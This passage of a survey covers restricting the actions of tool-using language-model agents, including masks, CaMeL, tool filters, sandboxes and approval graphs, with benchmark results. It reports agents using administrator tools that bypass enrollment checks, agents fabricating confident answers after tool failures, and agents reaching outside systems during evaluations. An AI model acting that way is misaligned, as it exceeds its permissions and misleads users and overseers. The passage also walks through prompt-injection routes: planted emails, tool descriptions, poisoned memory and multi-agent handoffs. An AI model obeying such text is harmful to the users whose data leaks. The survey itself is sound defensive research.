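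In Alshiekh and colleagues' experiments, shielded agents performed at least as well as unshielded ones, and in most cases learned better. The main drawback is that somebody has to build a model that specifies, at least approximately, when each action is unsafe. *Follow the STARs* (2025) describes shields as treating the policy as a black box and intervening only when a violation would otherwise be certain. Because a shield doesn't depend on how the agent works, the same design could protect an LLM agent if someone could model its environment well enough.

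### Masks in the training of language models

*VAM* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies reinforcement learning to language models, teaching two small Qwen models to choose chess moves with a method called verbalized action masking. The prompt describes the position, lists the legal moves, and then lists the allowed moves, from which the model must pick one. The model can still generate any token, but a program checks its answer. If the move isn't on the allowed list, the model receives a fixed penalty and the attempt ends.

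The list is there to make the model try different moves. The training method samples eight answers to each prompt and compares their rewards:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If all eight answers are the same move, none is better than average and the model learns nothing. VAM therefore checks whether the answers include the best move according to Stockfish, a chess program. If they don't, it removes the moves the model tried from the list and prompts the model again, so that it has to consider others, for up to four rounds.

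On 10,000 chess puzzles, models trained with VAM found the solution more often than models trained without it, and the 3-billion-parameter model with VAM outperformed the 7-billion-parameter model without it. Models trained with VAM also chose better moves in full games against Stockfish. The models trained without VAM were also given the list of legal moves, so the improvement probably comes from shortening that list during training.

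Penalties had failed on the larger μRTS maps, but a language model can read the list of legal moves and starts with some ability to follow it, which presumably let it earn rewards from the beginning. A finite penalty still leaves every forbidden move possible, so an agent with real tools would also need a gate that blocks forbidden actions. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that chess suits their method unusually well because software can list and score every legal move.

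*Expanding the Action Space of LLMs to Reason Beyond Language* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds the restriction into the model's softmax. The model has extra outputs alongside its ordinary tokens, such as one that opens a calculator and others that press the calculator's buttons. While the model reasons in text, it can write any token or open a tool. Once it opens the calculator, the softmax covers only the buttons, until "=" returns the result and the model goes back to writing text.

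A new output starts with the weights of a related word, so at first the model is about as likely to open the calculator as to write "calculate". To encourage tool use, the training software also takes some of the model's attempts, forces it to open the tool at a plausible point, and compares the rewards.

On four kinds of arithmetic problem, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 78.7% this way, compared with 68.2% for the best method that wrote tool calls as text. The gains were largest on Countdown, where the model must combine four numbers to reach a target. For Countdown, the table separates the effects of the new outputs from those of the forced tool use.

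| How the model calls the tool | Standard training | Training with forced tool use |
|---|---|---|
| As text | 58.2% | 67.2% |
| With separate outputs | 75.1% | 80.1% |

The separate outputs helped with both kinds of training. But they also removed the need to produce a text format and let the model see the calculator's response after each button, so the experiment doesn't show how much the restricted softmax contributed.

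The restriction couldn't by itself stop the model from entering wrong numbers, because the digit buttons can enter any number. When forced to use tools, a 3-billion-parameter model entered numbers that weren't in the problem about 0.74 times per attempt when it wrote calls as text, and almost never when it used the separate outputs. But a text-based model with standard training never did so. Adding a tool this way also requires access to the model's weights and probably further training, so the method is hard to use with a tool library that changes often.

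### Narrowing the choices of people

*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis et al., 2025) tested restricted action sets in a game played by 1,600 people about a forest fire on a 10 × 10 grid. At each step, the player picked one burning square to extinguish while the fire spread from the others.

An AI agent scored every burning square, with the scores scaled from 0 to 1, and the player could choose only a square a that satisfied

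score(a) + W ≥ best score − ε

where W is a small random number and ε sets how much freedom the player has. The best square was always available. With ε = 0.1 and scores of 1, 0.95 and 0.6, the player would normally choose between the first two. At ε = 1 the player could choose any burning square, and at ε = 0 almost always had to follow the AI agent.

Players did best with ε around 0.1, earning an average reward 29.65% higher than people who played without restrictions and 2.31% higher than the AI agent playing alone. The advantage over the agent is more surprising, because the agent was much better at the game than unaided people. People could apparently improve on the agent's choices when they chose only among squares that it rated highly. Straitouri and colleagues caution that they tested only one simple game. The measured gain may also be slightly too high, because it comes from the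 best of many settings they tried.

Unlike the masks for game agents, these sets exclude valid moves. The AI agent's scores determined which squares to leave out, and extinguishing one of those squares may sometimes have been the best move. The design process also differs, because training can adapt a machine's policy to its mask, whereas Straitouri and colleagues took people's habits as they were and searched for the amount of freedom that gave the best results. The same approach might help when an agent asks its user for a decision, for example by offering the two or three best replies to an email.

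### Game rules and tool permissions

The program that runs a game determines which actions are valid. For a tool agent, people write the contracts and permissions, and they can make mistakes or fail to update them. These mistakes are also more serious than gaps in a game's mask, because an unauthorized tool call often succeeds if nothing blocks it, while an invalid game move usually only wastes a turn.

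For the same reason, Zabounidis and colleagues' explanation only partly applies to permissions. They assume that invalid actions are worse than some valid alternative, but a forbidden tool call may be the fastest way to earn a reward. If a refund agent were rewarded for satisfying customers, training without a mask would teach it to skip the eligibility check. Training with a mask wouldn't teach it to avoid skipping the check, because the forbidden call would receive no gradient in the states where the mask blocks it. The gate would therefore have to stay in place after training.

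Most LLM agents first receive their candidate set after training, when a developer connects the model to an application's tools. The model may then put most of its probability on a forbidden tool, as in the `send_money` example. Unlike a game agent, it can read an explanation of what is unavailable and tell the user. VAM comes closer to training a model for changing candidate sets, because the allowed moves can differ between prompts, but nobody has shown that what a model learns from chess moves transfers to tools.

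An action mask rules out unsafe actions only if its definition of validity includes safety. Zabounidis and colleagues call an action valid when its preconditions hold and it has no catastrophic result, which excludes walking into lava. A game designer can mark the lava on the map, but whether an action in a mailbox is dangerous may depend on the text of a message.

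## Harm that stays possible inside the allowed set

A gate that enforces its candidate set perfectly will still allow some harmful calls, because the set has to contain whatever the task needs. If the user asks the agent to email Lee a summary of Dana's message, the agent must have `send_email`. The agent can then email the wrong person or send Lee a false summary.

### The right tool with the wrong arguments

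Argument rules catch a wrong recipient when the developer can list the right ones in advance. Often she can't, because the address is in a document that the agent hasn't read yet. CaMeL, a design from 2025, also checks where the address came from. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, but no outside data. It writes a Python program that contains every tool call the task may need.
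2. A separate model without tools does any work that involves reading untrusted text, such as summarizing an email.
3. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from. A value computed from others inherits their records.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the arguments and their records with a security policy, and refuses the call if it breaks the policy.

For the request about Dana's message, the program might be:

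```
email = search_emails(sender="Dana", subject="budget")
summary = reader_model("Summarize this message.", email)
send_email(to="lee@example.com", body=summary)
```

Text planted in the email can't add a fourth line, because the planning model never reads the email. It can change the summary, but the summary's record shows that the summary came from Dana's email. A policy could then let private data go only to people already entitled to read it. If the user had asked the agent to write to "the address in Dana's message", the recipient's record would also point to the email, and the policy could block the call or ask the user. Hardy's compiler couldn't track whose authority it was using for a file, and these records supply that kind of information.

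*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL and nine other defences on 57 of AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel tasks. It used AgentDojo's standard attack and a second attack that a model kept rewriting to get past the defence. The table shows the success rate of whichever attack did better.

| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Attacks that succeed, no defence | Attacks that succeed, CaMeL |
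|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 58.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 8.7% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 50.4% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 89.5% | 38.6% | 22.6% | 0.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 40.4% | 1.8% | 0.5% |

CaMeL stopped nearly every attack, but it lowered the agents' task completion rates by 25 to 51 percentage points. Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely followed planted instructions even without CaMeL, so it gained little protection for a large drop in completed tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues, one of whom also worked on CaMeL, describe the drop in earlier AgentDojo tests as comparatively modest. The choice of models may explain part of the difference. The planning model has to write a correct program without seeing any data, and all five models in the table come from their developers' smaller and cheaper lines. Ma and colleagues also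 cite a test on AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, in which CaMeL completed no tasks. CaMeL also needs a detailed policy for each new set of tools.

Some of the drawbacks are harder to avoid. In 40 of the 57 tasks, the agent has to find some information in outside content, such as the account number on a bill. A forged bill and a genuine one can arrive in the same file, so their account numbers have the same record of where they came from. The policy has to allow both, block both or ask the user.

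ROPE, a defence from several of the same researchers, traces only the sensitive arguments and blocks a call if one of them came from untrusted content instead of the user. With GPT-5.4-mini, agents using ROPE completed 66.7% of tasks, and at most 1.8% of attacks succeeded. This matches CaMeL's protection at less than half the cost. With GPT-4o-mini, they completed 59.6% of tasks, but up to 6.4% of attacks succeeded.

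Checking where a tool call's arguments came from also can't establish that a summary is true. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *AgentDojo* that a hotel listing can contain an instruction to recommend that hotel. An agent that follows it makes the same calls it would have made anyway but gives the user bad advice. All the attacks that got past CaMeL were in the travel tasks, which would fit this explanation.

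CaMeL's records can also get lost when one agent hands work to another. In a demonstration by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. One agent read the database, a coordinating agent wrote the summary, and a third agent sent it. All three used CaMeL. The coordinator pasted the summary into its instructions to the third agent, whose planning model treated the whole message as a trusted request. An instruction planted in the database therefore reached that planning model, and the third agent also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

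The remedy is to send instructions and data through separate channels, with their records attached. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL on its own, and none with the separate channels. The benchmark's attacks seldom exploited the weakness, though it is real.

A person's approval can also cover too much. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) compares two designs in a formal model of an agent. In the first, when a user, Alice, approves a reply, her approval permits the next `send_email` call, whatever it contains. A planted instruction can use up that approval to send her private data to the attacker, and her own reply is then never sent. In the second, she approves the exact arguments, so an injected call gets through only if it is identical to her reply. The remaining leak is negligible for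 most users. An attacker who can see when messages arrive might learn whether some piece of private data matches the reply, because a matching message would arrive one step early.

### Tools that serve both the task and the attack

When a task doesn't need the tool an attacker would use, removing that tool is simpler than checking its arguments. Debenedetti and colleagues tested this in 2024 with a defence they called a tool filter. Before reading any untrusted data, GPT-4o received the user's request and the list of tools, and selected the ones the task required. For "summarize my emails", it might select only `read_email`. The agent could then use only the selected tools for the rest of the task.

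The test paired 97 user tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 cases. Without a defence, the agent carried out the attacker's goal in 47.7% of cases in one set of results and 57.7% in another. The tool filter reduced this to 7.5% and slightly raised the share of user tasks that agents completed under attack, from 50.0% to 56.3%. The filter worked well because many user tasks only required reading, while the attackers' goals required writing or sending something.

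In 17% of the cases (about 107), the tools needed for the task were also enough for the attack. For example, an agent that has to pay a bill needs a payment tool, which an attacker can also use to take money. If all the attacks that still succeeded were among these cases, their success rate here was about 44%, close to the rate with no defence. The filter also fails when the agent can't know in advance which tools it will need, for example if the user asks it to do whatever a colleague's email requests.

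Later results depend on how strictly the model chooses. Shavit's replay of GPT-4o's logs came close to the 2024 result. *PromptArmor* (2025) reports much stricter choices with GPT-4.1, where 0.79% of attacks succeeded but agents under attack completed 18.80% of their tasks.

AgentDojo's figures for tasks completed under attack are somewhat too low for every defence. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that some planted text replaces information the task needs, such as the contents of a bill, so no agent could finish the task. That flaw was probably also present in 2024, when agents with the filter completed over half of their tasks, so the filter's low figure with GPT-4.1 is more likely due to the model leaving out tools that the tasks required.

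### General-purpose tools

A coding agent usually needs a shell, and that one entry in the candidate set lets it read files, delete them, install programs and send data over the network.

A developer can permit only certain commands and use a gate to inspect each one before it runs. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains that this is insufficient because a permitted command can start other programs, and the gate can't inspect what those programs do. For example, an agent that may both write and run a project's tests can run any code by putting it in a test. Attackers often use a permitted tool to reach a restricted one in this way.

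A sandbox limits the effects of a program instead of the commands that start it. The operating system enforces the limits on every process inside the sandbox, however that process began. NVIDIA's red team, which looks for weaknesses by attacking systems, considers three limits essential:

- The agent can connect only to approved network addresses. This makes it harder to send data out or give an attacker remote control.
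- It can't write files outside its working folder. Some files elsewhere run automatically, such as those that a shell loads when it starts.
- It can't change configuration files anywhere, even inside the working folder, because they may contain commands that run outside the sandbox.

The guidance also recommends blocking reads outside the working folder, keeping passwords and keys away from the agent, and running the sandbox in a virtual machine, which has its own operating system. The user should approve each exception separately, since a standing approval soon permits more than the user intended. To keep requests rare, the agent can work freely within its folder and use a few listed exceptions without approval. The user decides everything else case by case, except access to the most sensitive files, which nobody can approve.

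An agent in a good sandbox can still delete everything in its working folder or write faulty code there. It can also send data out through an approved website if the site lets anyone upload files. Sandboxes can fail too, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each reported that their agents had reached other organizations' systems during security evaluations.

### Sequences of permitted calls

Reading the user's contacts and sending an email are ordinary actions that a company may permit separately. Together, they let an agent email the whole contact list to a stranger. With ten tools and six steps, there are a million possible sequences before counting the arguments, so nobody can review them individually.

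A gate can still stop many harmful sequences by storing a few facts. Suppose it records whether the agent has read private data and whether it has read untrusted content. That gives four possible states, and the gate can block every tool that sends data out once the agent has read both, whichever of the million sequences led there.

The developer has to identify all the tools that send data out, including some that look harmless. In one of Dongol's examples, Alice asks for a summary of an email. The agent looks up her account number and then reads the email, which contains an instruction to fetch a web page whose address includes the number. The request delivers the number to the site's owner, even though fetching a page looks like reading.

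Dongol's solution is a fence, a rule that withholds every tool an injected instruction could use, starting when the agent first reads untrusted content and lasting until the task ends. If the agent reads the email, then the account number, and only then loses its sending tool, it can follow the planted instruction before the tool is removed. Removing the tool just before the agent reads the account number protects the number, but the agent may still reveal private data left in its memory from an earlier session.

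Dongol proved, with software that checks each step of the proof, that a fence at or before the first untrusted read prevents injected instructions from adding leaks. The proof assumes that each planted instruction causes a single call, and that the model's decision about when to obey doesn't depend on the secrets. Added leaks are those beyond what would leak from an agent with the same plan and gate whose model ignores planted text. A gate that refuses every call meets this standard but is useless. The proof covers only leaks, so it doesn't address an instruction to delete the user's files.

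The fence would block a reply to the email even if Alice wanted the agent to send one, so requiring approval of the exact message is better for that task.

#### Permission and authority

A candidate set lists only what the agent can do directly. The computer scientist Mark Miller calls this permission and distinguishes it from authority, which includes the effects a program can cause through other programs. Suppose an agent has no email tool but can save files to a shared folder, and another program mails every new file in that folder to the company's customers. The agent then has the authority to email every customer by saving a file, even though it has no permission to send mail.

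Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes a way to screen for such combinations in a company with many agents. The method links agent U to agent V if U can write something that V reads, or if the two can exchange messages, provided that their actions are far enough apart in the company's structure. The distance between two actions is

d = F · 2^−(2D + 1)

where D is the depth at which their branches of the company's structure meet, and F is a multiplier between 1 and 2 that is higher for sensitive resources. Finance and engineering meet only at the top (D = 0), so the distance is at least 0.5. Two engineering projects meet one level down (D = 1), so the distance is at most 0.25. With a threshold of 0.4, the method would flag a link between finance and engineering but ignore one between the two projects. A flagged link only means that one agent could influence another,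 so someone still has to examine what the agents do.

#### What software can work out about rights

Authority also grows when an agent can change permissions, for instance by sharing a folder with someone who can share it again. In 1976, Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman showed that no algorithm can determine, for every system, whether somebody could eventually acquire a given right.

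Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman's model is a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each object. Each cell lists rights, such as "read" or "share". A command checks that certain rights are present, then adds or removes rights, or creates or deletes rows and columns. The safety question is whether some sequence of commands can put a right in a cell that didn't have it. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman showed that such a table can imitate any computer program, with the right appearing exactly when the program stops. Alan Turing had already proved that no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will stop, so no algorithm can answer the safety question for every table and set of commands.

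The answer can be computed for restricted systems. If no command can create users or objects, the table has finitely many states, and software could in principle search them all. Even three users, ten files and two rights allow 2⁶⁰ different tables, though, which may be far too many to search. An algorithm can also answer the question if each command makes only one change. In the take-grant model, where rights spread only through "take" and "grant" links, an algorithm can answer it in time proportional to the size of the graph.

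An email agent with fixed folders and contacts is a finite system, but an agent that can create folders, accounts or other agents may not be. A developer who wants to know what an agent could ever do therefore has a reason to withhold tools that create things or change permissions. Even when no general method exists, she may be able to prove her own system safe. But all these results concern rights, so she also has to consider where data can go.

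#### Attacks that outlast a task

A harmful sequence can also span several tasks. Debenedetti and colleagues warn that if the runtime doesn't clear an agent's context between tasks, planted text could tell the agent to wait for a task that provides the right tools. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes a similar danger from documents that corrupt an agent's long-term memory and affect an unrelated session weeks later. Chu reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark that tests attacks of this kind. Clearing the context helps with the first problem. For stored memories, the runtime would have to record where each one came from and treat text from outside as untrusted whenever the agent recalls it.

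### Required actions that never happen

An agent can also cause harm by leaving something out. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "unfulfilled obligation" for a safety measure that an agent should have taken but didn't. In one example, an agent added a "remember me" option to a backup program's login page. The option worked, but the agent didn't make the server reject expired sessions, so an old login stayed valid for longer than intended.

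To find out how common this is, the researchers used SusVibes, a benchmark that separately tests whether an agent's code works and whether it is secure. They considered only code that worked. For each run that failed the security tests, they used GPT-5.6 Sol to judge from the record whether the agent had done something forbidden, left out something required, or both.

| Agent's model | Runs that failed the security tests | Runs with a forbidden action | Runs with an unfulfilled obligation |
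|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 80.77% | 30.00% | 56.92% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 75.82% | 33.52% | 45.60% |

These proportions depend on how the judging model separated omissions from forbidden acts. The missing session check could count as an omission, or as the forbidden act of writing insecure login code. The result is a problem for candidate sets either way, because the harmful step was an ordinary file edit, which a coding agent has to be allowed to make.

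Models are also poor at detecting omissions. Feng and colleagues collected 240 records of agents doing software tasks, half of them with at least one unfulfilled obligation, and had two experienced engineers check the labels. Of 14 existing models, the best found 48.97% of the missing actions. A model the researchers trained for this purpose found 57.52%. When a version of it advised an agent, the share of tasks the agent completed securely rose from 6.5% to 15.1%.

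A gate can stop an agent from declaring a task complete, but it can't make the agent act. Suppose the agent must decrypt a backup of customers' invoices into a temporary file and delete the file afterwards. The gate could withhold the "done" action until the file is gone. But the file remains if the agent crashes or reaches its step limit first, so it is safer for the runtime to delete temporary files at the end of every session. Both methods require someone to anticipate the obligation.

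A narrow candidate set can keep the agent from taking a necessary action. If the filter classifies deletion as high risk and withholds `delete_file`, the agent can't remove the decrypted invoices.

### False descriptions and wrong contracts

The list itself may be wrong, because an error in a tool's description or contract, whether accidental or introduced by a malicious supplier, can cause the model to be shown the wrong tool. If a calendar tool's contract falsely stated that the tool achieves `event_updated` in one step, CMTF would select it as the shortest path and might show the model nothing else.

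Tool descriptions can also contain instructions. Chu notes that a malicious MCP server can look legitimate to the agent while hidden instructions in its tool descriptions lead the agent to disclose private data. Defences against planted emails may not help. CaMeL's planning model reads tool descriptions as trusted before it writes the program, and Dongol excludes malicious descriptions from the proofs.

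The best defense is to treat tool descriptions and contracts like program code. A developer can review them before adding a tool, keep a copy of the approved version, and have the gate suspend the tool if its supplier changes anything. Test runs can reveal a contract that overstates what the tool does, and checking each result against the contract, as ToolGate does, can catch some errors the tests missed.

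Permissions that another service enforces, such as a read-only mail session, still apply when the list of allowed actions is wrong. But they can't control what an outside supplier does with text the agent has already passed to that supplier's tool, so the developer also has to limit which data each supplier's tools may receive.

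## Sets that are too narrow, and ways to widen them

A task may need a tool that the developer has withheld to prevent harm. Suppose the user asks the agent to email Lee a summary of Dana's message about the budget, and a filter such as CMTF offers only `search_emails`. The agent searches for mail from Dana with "budget" in the subject line and finds nothing.

### One failed search

The empty result could have any of these causes:

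- The message is in an archive that `search_emails` doesn't cover. The library contains `search_archive`, but nobody wrote a contract for it, so the filter never lists it.
- The recorded state is out of date. It contains Dana's old address, and she has since changed it.
- The mail server's search function is down, and the tool returns an empty list instead of an error.
- The user misremembered, and now writes that the message came from Omar.

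In the first three cases, the state still lacks a message identifier, so Babu and Iyer's filter still includes `search_emails`. In the fourth case, `search_emails` is the right tool, but only if something updates the sender's name in the state. A retriever's shortlist can also leave out the right tool, and RACG at a low λ withheld tools the task needed.

A longer list of actions helps only if the agent can tell what went wrong. *Bench2Robust* (2026) adds tool failures to existing benchmarks. Depending on the task, the agent has to retry, switch to an equivalent tool, or recognize that nothing will work. Seven models attempted ten groups of tasks, and performance fell in 69 of the 70 combinations, by up to 46.7 percentage points. In *Beyond Function Calling* (2026), agents called the same tool again after 44–76% of failures and gave up immediately after fewer than 12%. They could often recover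 once they knew what was wrong with the tool, so the main difficulty was diagnosis.

An agent that can't find Dana's message may also invent a summary of it. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) introduced faults into 30 tasks that used real files, a database and a local web server. Agents recovered correctly in 19–68% of runs and ended with a confident fabrication in 6–26%. Faults that returned partial data led to the highest fabrication rates, up to 38%, while agents tended to report failure honestly after outright denials. A search tool that is down should therefore return an error rather than an empty list, which the agent can mistake for a real answer.

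### When the user changes the request

Suppose the agent finds the message and drafts the summary, and the user approves sending it to Lee. The user then writes, "Send it to Kim instead." If the gate keeps the old approval, the summary can still go to Lee. If it discards every approval, the user has to reconfirm things that haven't changed.

The Authorization Closure Graph (ACG) of Wang and colleagues discards only what the change affects. Besides the user's instructions and the evidence from trusted sources, the graph contains values that software derives from them. Every node has a version number, and each derived value records the versions of the nodes it came from. If Δ is the set of nodes that a change alters directly, the software marks as out of date

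I = Δ ∪ {every node that depends on a node in Δ}.

Here Δ contains the recipient's name. The address and the approval of the finished message depend on that name, so both become invalid. The permission to read Dana's message doesn't depend on the recipient, so it stays valid.

A derived value can be authorized by the instruction it follows from, by a limit the user has set, or by a separate confirmation from the user. Confirmation is for consequences the user may not have noticed. For example, a customer who pays a $348 fare with a $500 nonrefundable certificate loses $152, and her approval of the payment doesn't extend to that loss.

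Before a call runs, the gate lists everything it lacks. It blocks the call if a business rule forbids it, whatever the user wants, and authorizes the call if nothing is missing. Otherwise it computes the smallest repair:

F = {m ∈ M : no other item in M leads to m by inheritance alone}

where M is the set of missing items. For the message to Kim, M might contain Kim's address, the "To" line built from that address, and the user's approval. The "To" line follows automatically from the address, so F contains only the address and the approval. The software looks up the address and asks the user one question. Wang and colleagues prove that F is the unique smallest set that covers M, but this applies to a single check. The lookup might reveal that Kim works for another company, which could require a further question.

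ACG was tested on 164 airline and retail tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark with simulated customers, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash. The table adds up the results for the three models. AgentSpec applies fixed checks to each call, and ToolGuard applies checks compiled from the written policy.

| Gate | Tasks with an unsafe change, of 492 | Tasks completed safely, of 492 |
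|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 336 |
| AgentSpec | 41 | 353 |
| ToolGuard | 43 | 294 |
| Progent | 45 | 270 |
| ACG | 8 | 378 |

ACG was the only gate that greatly reduced unsafe changes and also clearly increased the number of tasks completed safely. On the airline tasks, a version of ACG that discarded all authority after a change and asked for every missing item made unsafe changes in 18 of 150 tasks, compared with 6 for the full system. But each model attempted each task only once, and developers wrote ACG's rules for these two domains by hand.

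A separate test, ClosureBench, changed permissions or facts just before a recorded action. A gate that reused old approvals completed 87.5% of the cases but only 25.0% safely. When each gate could obtain up to four missing items, ACG completed 91.7% safely. A version that asked for every missing item completed 69.4%, and one that discarded all authority completed 37.5%. Wang and colleagues built these cases to test the mechanism, so the percentages don't show how often such changes occur in real work.

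### Stronger tools as a fallback

If `search_emails` is down, the developer could let the agent use an administrator's tool that exports the whole mailbox. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* suggests that agents would often use such a tool too soon. In its benchmark, each ordinary tool fails once and then works. The benchmark counts using a powerful tool as unnecessary if the agent hasn't first tried all three ordinary ones.

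Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B and about 2.6% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet. Tool failures had a large effect even on a careful model. GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in only 5 of the 544 scenarios, but it switched to a powerful tool in 13 scenarios after one ordinary tool had failed and in 35 after two had failed. In one case, a smaller model was enrolling a student when the enrollment service returned an error with an instruction to retry. Instead of retrying, the model used an administrator's tool that bypassed the enrollment checks.

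Training models to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably stop them from using powerful tools unnecessarily. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B's score for harmful behavior fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its unnecessary use of powerful tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Instructions to use the least privilege and to retry ordinary tools helped, but less so once tools began to fail.

Training models to try ordinary tools before powerful ones worked better. The researchers trained Qwen models on worked examples and then with reinforcement learning. The base reward was 1 for finishing with ordinary tools alone, 0.3 for using a powerful tool after trying all the ordinary ones, and −1 for using one earlier. Qwen3-8B's unnecessary use of powerful tools fell to 27.0%, with little change in its general abilities. However, ordinary tools in the training tasks also failed once and then worked, so the models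 may have learned that a second attempt always succeeds, which would waste steps during a long outage.

These results are a reason not to list a stronger tool alongside the ordinary ones and let the model decide when to use it. Code outside the model can withhold the stronger tool until the ordinary ones have failed for a set time, and then still require authorization. But an attacker who can overload the mail server could cause those failures. A fallback with no more power than the original, such as a second read-only search service, avoids this problem.

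### What a closed list costs

*Knowledge Graphs as Files* (Bai, Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared fixed tools with code on questions about knowledge graphs, which are databases of things and the relations between them. The questions covered products, research papers and biomedicine. The four fixed tools searched the graph, opened a record, listed a record's neighbors and described the database. GPT-6 Luna answered 710 questions under each condition.

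| What the agent could use | First answer correct | Median calls per question |
|---|---|---|
| Graph tools without the neighbor tool | 47.7% | 16.5 |
| All four graph tools | 72.8% | 17 |
| All four graph tools, called from code | 74.2% | 6 |
| Complete graph files, with shell commands but no code | 68.3% | 14 |
| Complete graph files, with shell commands and code | 75.2% | 10 |

Leaving out the neighbor tool lowered the score by 25.1 percentage points, but the complete set of fixed tools scored only 2.4 points below code with full access to the files. That gap is about 17 of 710 questions, based on one run of each condition. The fixed tools did slightly better on the product questions.

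Most of the accuracy lost with the closed list was on questions that required many lookups. In one, the agent had to find papers on a particular topic from the University of the Balearic Islands. The graph contained 66 of the university's researchers, but the neighbor tool returned at most 20 at a time, and the agent never found the right paper. Full access to the files raised accuracy over the fixed tools by 9.0 points on the 100 questions for which both tool-based agents called the neighbor tool at least ten times, and by 1.3 points on the other 610.

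Running code carried little risk because the agent could only read the graph and a sandbox blocked network access. In a mailbox, unrestricted code could also send and delete messages. Calling the fixed tools from code is a useful compromise, because the program could reach the graph only through those tools and the agent still got more than half of the improvement. However, a gate would have more calls to check. Graph-tool calls averaged 45.1 per question from code, compared with 18.4 when the model called the tools directly.

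### Rebuilding the list at every step

A list can also stay short while its contents change. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *DYNAACT*, tested this on reasoning problems, where an action is a general hint about what to do next, not a tool call. A large Llama model first extracted 40,822 hints from a collection of 24,652 problems. At each step, the software builds a list of five by repeatedly adding the hint that most increases

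F = 0.9 · utility + 0.1 · diversity.

Utility estimates how much the hints would help from the current state, and diversity is higher when the hints differ from one another. The software then simulates several continuations from each hint and follows the most promising one.

On a set of 500 mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B reached 61.0% accuracy with this method. A competing method, rStar, also offered five actions, but they were a fixed set that people had written in advance. It reached 54.2% in about the same time. Removing the diversity term lowered accuracy to 53.8%, even though the term has a small weight in the formula. On the other five benchmarks, the gains over the best competing method were only about 0.5 to 2 points.

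The results concern a small 2024 model, and an agent can't take back an email the way a reasoning program can discard a bad continuation. Still, the value of diversity probably carries over to tools. Five search tools that rely on the same mail server are less diverse than they look, because a single outage disables them all. Permissions would still have to limit which tools the software can choose from.

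### Who decides to widen the set

A developer can prepare extra actions in advance, let the agent ask the user for more access, or have the gate grant permission for a single call.

| Way of widening | Who decides | How long the extra access lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery set | The developer, before the task | For every task |
| Request to the user | The user, when the agent asks | For one call, a session or indefinitely |
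| Permission for one call | The user or a rule written in advance | Until that call runs |

A recovery set is a short list of actions that the agent receives after a failure. Babu and Iyer suggest retrying, verifying, asking the user, using a fallback tool, escalating or aborting. *ToolMenuBench* can include such a list, but they report no results for one. For the failed search, the set might let the agent retry once, look up Dana's current address, search the archive, ask the user or stop. These actions don't need approval if they have no more power than the tool that failed. If the archive holds confidential mail, `search_archive` should require a separate permission.

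A request to the user can cover cases the developer didn't foresee, but it depends on the user reading it. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described becoming less careful, clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping the review when short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had approved all actions automatically. In 31, the request didn't explain the action's effects. For example, the command `python3 setup.py` looks routine but can run any code in that file.

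Asking users for approval less often helps only if the remaining limits are sound. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reports that letting Claude Code act without approval inside a sandbox reduced approval requests by 84%. An "always allow" button also reduces requests, but it widens the candidate set for later tasks. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that the only alternative in commercial agents is often a language model that reviews the calls, and that users may have little or no control over it. The decision then depends on a model's judgment again.

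*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that even a careful user can approve separate steps that together do something he has forbidden. A refusal can also be too narrow. If the user refuses `search_archive` to keep old mail private, the agent may look for the same mail in a shared folder. The gate should therefore record both the tool he refused and what he wants to protect.

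Granting permission for only one call limits the damage from a mistaken approval. ACG stores the exact call and the versions of the facts it was based on, checks them again just before the call runs, and then uses up the permission. In the email example, a rule could allow one archive search, restricted to messages from Dana, without asking the user.

When ACG does need to ask the user for permission, it can request approval for a fixed group of actions together, such as booking two passengers on the same flight. When Wang and colleagues replaced shared authority with a separate grant for each action, the number of airline tasks with an unsafe change rose from 6 to 18 out of 150.
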